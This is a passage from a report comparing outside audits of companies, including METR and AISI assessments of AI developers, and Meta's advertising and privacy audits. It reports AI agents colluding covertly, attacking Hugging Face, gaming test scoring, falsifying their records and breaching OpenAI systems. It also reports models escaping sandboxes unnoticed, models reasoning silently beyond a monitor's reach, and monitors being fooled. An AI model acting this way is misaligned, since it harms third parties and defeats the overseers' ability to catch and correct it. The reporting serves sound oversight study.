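| October 20 | Risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Anthropic | Review of the company's report |
| October 22 | Systems for monitoring internal agents | OpenAI | METR's own test |
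| November 5 | Risk from AI automating research | Anthropic | Review of the company's report |

All four reviews of a company's own report concern Anthropic, so they can't show how well other developers' arguments would withstand review. Anthropic may be more open to criticism than its rivals, or it may just write more reports of this kind.

In these reviews, METR checks whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. For the first review, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and then a March 3 revision, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. It thought the first version mostly presented the evidence clearly.

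METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that assessed the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automated research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, though the conclusion could still be correct.

Anthropic then planned to revise the section, and METR wrote an updated review that accounted for the expected changes. METR promised to publish another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This follow-up was useful and much quicker than in the rights audits, where outsiders usually had to wait a year or more for the company's own account of what it had changed.

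The evidence was harder for outsiders to check. METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public material, including a staff survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this material through other projects with the company, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the material out of the report.

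METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the study of four companies, went further because METR made its own assessment instead of grading the companies' work. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI agents. METR looked at what the agents could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would catch them.

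METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

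METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. Some of this evidence came from incidents that companies had reported privately to METR, which an outsider without access would have missed.

The closest look at a company's defences came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher fooled or disabled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes in the same way. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to fool or disable the monitors.

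In its progress report for supporters, METR calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far. METR has an interest in saying so, but the access was unusual. Neither Murphy and Cacace nor WilmerHale described testing a client's AI systems themselves.

METR ran a second exercise from August to October. One result appears to be the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR features on its home page. If METR repeats such studies regularly, readers can compare a company with its own past results, which one-off rights audits rarely allowed.

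### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in that METR investigated began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. They planned to stay two days, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, as it disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

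The return visits gave METR much more evidence. On the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and wrote), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

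METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. They also researched ways to tamper with their own records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but every successful case METR found was a small experiment.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and how the agents worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

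A company might like that question because the answer could shift some blame onto the test, but it was still worth asking. ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets couldn't be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that it was usually agents with impossible tasks that looked for ways to cheat.

The agreement left out several of the questions that a regulator or a victim might ask first:

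- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had led to the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent a repeat.

According to The Decoder, METR itself had proposed that outsiders look into the causes and the fixes, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six days of work at OpenAI were closer to the quick first inquiry that METR thought could establish basic facts. Like BSR's rapid review for Meta, the work was fast partly because it left the hardest questions for later, and there is no guarantee that anyone outside OpenAI will get to answer them.

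METR also had to rely on OpenAI for evidence. It couldn't search the company's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI vouched that the transcripts were unredacted, but METR could check for itself whether any agents were missing. It tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

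Another weakness was that METR used AI agents to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR warned that the model often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it might have deliberately misled the team. METR saw no specific case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

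OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

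OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. METR admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

That admission is probably the best evidence of what can put pressure on an assessor in place of a fee. METR had no payment to lose, but it wanted OpenAI and other developers to keep giving it access. Murphy and Cacace were in a similar position when they wrote about Facebook while discussing further work there. In both cases the published findings still embarrassed the company, so the pressure didn't silence the authors, but readers can't know what they would have written if they had been less careful.

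OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR hadn't seen the report before publication and did not check its claims.

### AISI on monitoring

AISI's December report looks across many models, rather than at a single company, to assess whether developers can still catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

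In May 2026 AISI warned that the conditions that make such monitoring possible were likely to weaken. It then measured those conditions in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute published the paper on December 2 with a shorter account, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

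One measure was how hard a problem a model could solve without writing down its reasoning, since a monitor can only read written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

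AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated "sandbox", a closed environment that restricts what an agent can do. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated steps.

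The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. If those are counted, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. AISI had also told the models to try to escape, so the test shows what they could do, not what they would do without that instruction. That is still worth knowing, because a developer's safeguards should work even if a model behaves badly.

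AISI concluded that monitoring remained useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. As an outside body, AISI measured the same property in successive models and published the figures. The rights audits mostly lacked results of this kind. Airbnb did something similar with booking rates, but it measured its own performance.

The report also shows the limits of what AISI discloses. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the codename DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not name the developer. It may have had a good reason, such as protecting a product before launch, but customers can't ask the developer about the result, and outsiders can't check later whether the developer fixed the problem.

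### What the developers want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view. The forum is a body of leading AI developers, and the report describes practices that its members use or have considered. It lists three reasons to bring in an outsider:

| Purpose | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Checks the developer's own tests and reasoning | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
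| Robustness | Tests the model with different methods | AISI's tests before release |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks | Specialist testing in biology or classified fields |

The first two examples are the closest matches from 2026 and do not come from the forum. METR's work on Hugging Face doesn't fit well in any row because the forum was writing about how developers assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, not what happens after something goes wrong.

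The forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal work, which is sensible because staff know their systems better than outsiders can. It also expects developers to engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer would judge when a test is worthwhile, much as Amazon judged which part of its workforce most needed an audit.

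Some of the forum's practical objections are strong. Repeating a developer's test exactly may require a nearly identical copy of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to provide. Few organisations can do this work securely and well. Without agreed technical standards, two assessors may design their tests so differently that nobody can compare the results.

The security worry applies to assessors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. That month AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. A developer may therefore hesitate to hand over an unreleased model because of security concerns, not because it is hiding something.

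The forum and Brundage and colleagues agree that the field is young and lacks standards, but they disagree about how deep assessments should go. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper access and say the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The forum prefers to match the depth of each assessment to the model and its risks. Both groups have a stake in this, since deeper assessments would bring more work for assessors and higher costs for developers.

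### Recommendations and refusals

Assessors give advice, but nobody appears to have compiled it the way Meta listed the 117 items from its civil rights audit. The nearest equivalent is an October 2025 METR post about gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. The post covers the changes METR recommended to OpenAI's experiments on the models' dangers and how OpenAI followed up. It deals with only one project, so it can't show how often OpenAI or the wider industry implements assessors' recommendations.

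A count may also suit this work less well than it suited the rights audits. METR and AISI often produce findings, such as "this argument lacks support" or "this monitor missed these attempts", rather than lists of things to do, and a developer could respond to the same finding in several ways. But METR's two tests of monitoring systems, at Anthropic and OpenAI, each found new vulnerabilities. A public table could list each vulnerability and whether the company had fixed it, with the details withheld until they were safe to release.

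Refusals are even harder to count. In the three cases from 2026, no developer is known to have turned an assessor away or stopped the work early, and OpenAI tripled the time it had first offered. Four companies took part in METR's study of internal agents, but the list of participants doesn't show whether METR approached others. Under confidentiality rules like METR's, a developer could decline a request or end a test without the public finding out.

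In the year's clearest interruption, an assessor, AISI, paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It could then resume most of its testing. AISI had named those three changes in its August incident report, so readers could compare what it promised with what it said it had done.

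## Do legal requirements make outside audits more independent and lasting?

A legal requirement can make a company keep its promises as long as someone enforces it, but it doesn't make the auditor independent. Two legal settlements changed Meta's advertising system more than its voluntary civil rights audit did. Yet the privacy assessments that a government order required Facebook to commission were favorable for a period when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was collecting its users' data. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

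### The 2019 advertising settlement

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. By September 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users had brought five lawsuits and complaints over housing, job and credit ads. Facebook settled them in March 2019, during Murphy's audit, and paid about $5 million, according to Fortune (2019).

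Facebook agreed to build a separate system for these ads. Advertisers using it couldn't target people by age, gender or zip code, and had to cover at least 15 miles around any place they chose, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019). Murphy and Cacace credited Facebook with these limits in 2020, but Facebook had accepted them to settle the lawsuits.

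The housing agreement also let the groups that had sued check whether Facebook was complying. Under the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), they could place test ads as long as they took steps to keep users from seeing them, and Facebook gave up its right to object. Airbnb, by comparison, shut down the accounts of the researchers who tested its hosts. Facebook also had to send the alliance a report before meetings every six months. If the groups found a breach, Facebook had 60 days to fix it. If it didn't, the groups could go to mediation at Facebook's expense and then to a federal court, whereas Murphy and Cacace could only publish their objections.

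These groups were also more independent of Facebook than a hired auditor would be. They received $1.95 million plus $500,000 in advertising credit in a one-time settlement, so they had no fee to lose by complaining. The arrangement was less open than an audit, though. Facebook could mark what it told the groups as confidential, and it had to confirm which targeting tools it offered but not how advertisers used them.

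The agreement limited what advertisers could choose, but it also left a large gap because Facebook's algorithms still decided which eligible users saw an ad. An advertiser could ask for everyone within 15 miles of a block of flats and still reach mostly white users. Claims Journal (2022) reported that the Justice Department made this point when it brought its own case in June 2022.

### What the Justice Department added

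The department sued Meta in 2022 and settled the same day. The settlement required Meta to stop using "Special Ad Audience", a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, for housing ads. Murphy and Cacace had pressed Facebook about bias in such tools in 2020.

Meta also had to build a system, under court oversight, to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw housing ads. The fine was only $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. That is trivial for Meta, so the pressure to comply must have come from the court order and the publicity.

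Meta launched the new system in January 2023. As of late 2021, it had not listed any of the civil rights audit's items on algorithmic bias as implemented. The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, who had asked for much broader changes than one system for one kind of ad. The legal route was also slow, with more than six years between ProPublica's first report and the launch.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

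Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), works inside the auction that Meta runs each time it has space to show a user an ad. Each competing ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a rating for the ad's quality. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. Even if an advertiser targets everyone equally, the response estimates can steer an ad towards one group.

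Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the VRS corrects for this:

1. It identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates what share of all the ads shown to that audience went to each group, such as women or Hispanic users.
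3. Once the housing ad is running, it calculates what share of that ad's views went to each group.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and divides by two. The result is the ad's variance.
5. It raises or lowers the bids for particular users to bring the variance down, and keeps measuring while the ad runs.

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's ad views, but men account for only 40% of a housing ad's views. Both shares are off by 10 points, so the variance is (10 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10%. Meta would have to shift a tenth of the ad's views from women to men to remove the difference.

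Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The settlement did not require every ad to meet a limit. Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for a certain share of its housing ads, and below 5% for a smaller share. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads that finished running between May and August 2024 and had more than 1,000 views:

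| Measure | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, and also passed a similar set that included smaller ads. But about one in seven of the larger ads missed the 10% limit for race.

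### Who checked the system

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the official reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. This improved on the voluntary audits, in which nobody outside the company could veto an auditor.

Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse the totals for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the results. In October 2024 its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match is weak evidence on its own, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to the same totals.

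Guidehouse also tested the process with 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional ads that it had created. It had Meta run them through Meta's sampling and race estimates, then compared the results with its own. Guidehouse found that some ad views dropped out of the calculation and that some samples of users were smaller than planned. Meta still met every target after Guidehouse made worst-case adjustments for these problems. But Guidehouse had no records of individual users and, according to Imana and colleagues, placed no test ads. It could confirm that Meta's method was sound, but had little way to check whether the totals Meta supplied were true.

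Imana and colleagues had even less access but asked a more useful question. They bought pairs of identical ads on Meta's platform, with the VRS applied to only one ad in each pair. The VRS reduced variance, but it also made each person more expensive to reach. Advertisers, rather than Meta, therefore paid for the fairer delivery, and the same budget reached fewer people looking for housing or work.

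They also found weaknesses in the target itself:

- It counts views instead of people, so Meta could meet it by showing an ad to the same users repeatedly.
- It gives an ad with 1,000 views the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could concentrate on correcting small ads.
- Meta could close a gap by showing the ad less to the better-served group, which helps nobody.

The researchers showed that the settlement allowed these outcomes, but did not show that Meta had sought them. They also tested a simpler method that splits an advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS, so Meta could have complied without raising costs.

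Guidehouse had no information on costs, and its job was to verify the agreed targets, so it couldn't have raised most of these objections. A fixed standard gave the review a clear result, which most rights audits lacked. But Meta had helped negotiate the standard, and Guidehouse had no mandate to say it was a poor one.

### After the supervision

The settlement and the court's supervision ran until June 27, 2026, but new results stopped appearing on the Justice Department's case page well before then. The department listed five reports by Guidehouse and last updated the fifth in December 2024. A year later, the page listed nothing newer, although about three more reports should have been due. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from January 24, 2025, four days after President Trump took office, and had not changed by January 2026.

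Guidehouse may have kept working even though the department was not publishing its reports. Meta's legal duties had not changed, but for much of the settlement's last two years, outsiders could not tell whether Meta was meeting its targets.

Some of the changes remained after the supervision ended. Meta's instructions for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, still barred targeting by gender or zip code in May 2026, a month before the deadline. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks company policy changes, shows that in September Meta's help page still covered special categories for housing, job and financial ads.

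Meta had also gone beyond its legal duties. It applied targeting limits in Canada from 2020 and in Europe from 2021. In October 2023 it extended the VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, as announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), although the department's case had concerned only housing. Because Meta had already built the system, extending it was probably easier than justifying weaker protection for job seekers than for tenants.

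Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it still runs the VRS. Advertisers can't tell from their accounts because Meta doesn't report the system's changes to their bids. Finding out would require buying ads and running an experiment, as Imana and colleagues did. The advertising changes lasted longer than the diversity programmes that Meta ended in January 2025, but the most technical change, the VRS, may no longer be in use.

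### The privacy assessments that Facebook passed

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about their privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access other companies had to users' information and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years.

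Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC for the audits. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but its leaders and veterans saw possible conflicts of interest, the Daily Herald reported. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said the country had been trying to regulate "on the cheap".

PwC's third assessment, in 2017, found that Facebook's "privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, published that finding after obtaining a redacted copy of the assessment (EPIC (2018)). PwC concluded that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy, according to Reuters' *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018).

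EPIC's *FOIA Cases* reports that Cambridge Analytica collected data between 2014 and 2016, affecting 87 million users. PwC's second assessment covered February 2013 to February 2015 and its third covered the next two years, so the collection took place during the periods covered by both.

PwC gave an opinion on Facebook's controls, which was narrower than the headlines implied, and did not claim that nobody had misused any data. But the order was partly about what outside apps could do with users' information, so an assessment that could give a good result while millions of people's data left through one of those apps missed one of its main purposes. PwC may have tested too little or asked the wrong questions, but the redactions make it hard to tell which.

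The FTC did follow up on the assessments. In June 2015, its staff asked how PwC had treated the companies that Facebook had bought. But Facebook marked its reply as confidential, and the letter became public only through a records request three years later (Facebook, 2018). The assessments were also hard to obtain, so outside experts had little chance to notice what the regulator had missed.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order, which required the assessor to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on what managers said. Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify the company's compliance every quarter. Under this order a different firm, Protiviti, reported gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

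Facebook hired the assessor both times, so being paid by Facebook can't explain why the second report was more critical. Two plausible reasons are the new rules on evidence and the assessor's wish to avoid publicly repeating PwC's mistake.

### Audits of platforms in Europe and hiring tools in New York

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires an annual outside audit of every online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform picks and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. A firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audit's subject in the year before or after the audit. The ban on selling related services might well have stopped Murphy and Cacace from agreeing to further consulting for Facebook.

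The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. It must then publish the audit and its response. It can remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but regulators get the complete text. Under a rule like this, Meta could still have withheld parts of its India assessment from the public for safety reasons, but not from a regulator.

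A platform that ignores its auditor without a good reason risks an investigation by the European Commission, which can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The law's duties to reduce "systemic risks" are so broad that two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a platform has done enough. The first audits came out only in late 2024, so it is too early to say whether they have improved anything for users.

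New York City's law on hiring software has a clearer but poor record. Since July 2023, employers have needed an annual bias audit for any automated tool that plays a large part in their hiring decisions. The employer or its supplier arranges the audit, and the employer publishes a summary showing how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. The law doesn't require the employer to fix any bias the audit finds, although other discrimination laws still apply.

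Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't influence decisions enough to count. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate a compliance rate, and no one else could without information from inside the companies.

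City officials did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. If a company can decide without consequence that the law doesn't apply to it, it is almost as free to avoid an audit as a company that was never asked for one.

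### The AI rules in December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already passed similar laws, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

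| Rules | Outside check | Who picks and pays | What is published | If the developer ignores the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, in force January 2027 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | Safety framework; audit results, under rules in the law | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, but only for breaking the law |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None required | The developer, if it wants one | Safety framework; the role of any outside evaluators | No penalty for rejecting advice; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law |
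| New York RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | None required | The developer, if it wants one | Safety framework | No penalty for rejecting advice; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Outside evaluation under the voluntary code, with exceptions | The developer | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | The Commission can test the model, restrict it, or fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

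All three state laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). In California and New York, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that it has complied, while in Illinois an auditor will check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move towards independent verification.

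The Illinois audit will have some of the weaknesses of the VRS review. The developer writes its own framework, so it can promise less and pass more easily. It also chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't appear to have a veto like the Justice Department's over Guidehouse. The law sets rules on the auditor's access and on publication, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a developer shouldn't be able to keep the results to itself as Meta did in India. But the developer can refuse any recommendation that neither the law nor the framework requires, as Facebook could with Murphy's.

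The EU's AI Act relies less on auditors. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require an outside audit. The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, calls for independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, including those of companies that didn't sign. If it has the staff to do this, models can be checked by someone the developer neither chose nor paid.

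### Arguments for and against a mandate

Baik and Sridharan argue that a law would hold all companies to the same standard, while voluntary audits reach only those that give in to pressure. This is perhaps the best argument for a mandate, because the companies that refuse a voluntary audit may be the ones that most need it. Regular audits would also let outsiders compare a company with its rivals and with its own past results, as Guidehouse's reports briefly did for housing ads.

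The main risk is that companies will do only what the auditor measures. Some of Murphy and Cacace's most important criticisms concerned choices that were probably legal, such as exempting politicians from fact-checking. An auditor hired to check compliance with a law might have had no reason to mention them. A company can also use a passing result on a required audit to deflect more probing questions. Developers could prevent this by continuing to invite open-ended assessments like METR's, but the Illinois law can't ensure that they will want to.

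Another problem is that few organisations can do this work and have no compromising ties to the developer. The EU code makes an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. The Illinois requirement will cover only a handful of companies at first, which keeps demand manageable. But an auditing firm with three or four possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. METR takes no fees, so it avoids this problem, but it may not want to spend its time on annual compliance checks.

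Politics can also weaken a mandate. The Justice Department seems to have stopped publishing Guidehouse's reports even though the settlement hasn't changed. The Illinois law should be more durable because it has no end date, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Illinois has also barred its cities from passing their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so cities couldn't step in if the state stopped enforcing the law.

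Congress could also override state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The industry may be less hostile. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Such support would make the laws harder to repeal, though companies may prefer the shared rules to the audit requirement that only Illinois has added.

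## Would the proposed safeguards for AI audits fix the weaknesses seen in rights audits?

The proposed safeguards could do a lot about narrow audits and companies scoring their own progress, because an AI auditor with enough access can choose its own tests and repeat them. They would do less about companies choosing their auditors, since the most detailed proposal leaves open who should pay. Withdrawn commitments get the least attention, and neither that proposal nor the standards for civil rights audits would require a company to notify the public or give reasons before withdrawing one.

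### How far the comparison holds

Rights auditors and AI assessors both depend on the company's consent and information, and often on its money. An assessor can work without the company's money, as METR does, but still needs the company to grant access. The two kinds of work also differ in ways that affect which lessons from rights audits apply to AI assessments.

Rights auditors often have to weigh one value against another. Murphy and Cacace thought Facebook gave free expression too much weight, and no experiment could have settled whether they were right. AI assessors spend much of their time on measurements, such as testing whether a model can write a working attack on a piece of software. If two assessors disagree about the result, they can run the test again.

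Who does the measuring therefore matters less, as long as others can repeat it. But Brundage and colleagues point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill. Somebody also has to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable. An assessor who wanted to please a developer could put less effort into testing and still report accurate numbers. Independence still matters for AI assessments, though more for the choice of tests and the conclusions than for the scores.

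AI systems also change much faster than hiring policies. A developer can make a system more dangerous by connecting its model to a new tool or loosening a filter, without releasing a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so annual updates like Meta's would be far too slow. Reversals would also be harder to spot. Axios published the memo in which Meta ended its diversity programmes, but a changed filter setting may leave no trace outside the company. However, software can monitor settings continuously, which it can't easily do for a company's treatment of job applicants.

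Finally, some AI findings are dangerous to publish. A report explaining how to get a model's help with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and even the test questions may have to stay secret. Meta gave a safety reason for withholding its India assessment, but outsiders couldn't tell how much it mattered. AI developers will more often have a good safety reason to withhold the details of a danger. That reason will rarely justify withholding whether an assessment took place, what it examined or how many problems remain, so the case for publishing those facts is as strong as it was for rights audits.

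### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical work | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
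| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of testing one system, with a few private documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months spent on one or more systems and the company's practices, including repeats of its own tests | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Hidden systems; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
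| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all systems, with constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

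They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as their source acknowledges, and the lowest may be too low. In six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access, not counting salaries.

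The levels also help explain what went wrong in the rights audits. WilmerHale relied mainly on interviews and internal documents at Google, which is roughly comparable to AAL-1. BSR's review of Meta was closer to AAL-2 because it examined enforcement data and individual decisions. But even AAL-2 might not have revealed the hate speech research that Facebook didn't share with Murphy and Cacace, because auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An auditor would need something like AAL-3 to expect to find material that a company had deliberately withheld.

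### What the Civil Rights Audit Standards require

An 11-member committee of business executives, civil rights experts, investors and worker advocates developed the standards that PolicyLink published in July 2024. The committee drew on audits published up to February 2024. The nine standards cover scope, the auditor, stakeholders, access, rigour, transparency, timeliness, frequency and board oversight.

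Several of the requirements would have changed earlier audits. A company must announce an audit within 30 days of hiring the lead auditor and settling the timetable, whereas Google kept its audit quiet for about 18 months. If someone has asked for the audit in good faith, the company must do its best to agree with them on the scope, timetable and auditor. The auditor meets them at the start and again before finalising the recommendations. Amazon's shareholders, who asked for a broad audit and got a narrow one, would have had stronger grounds to object.

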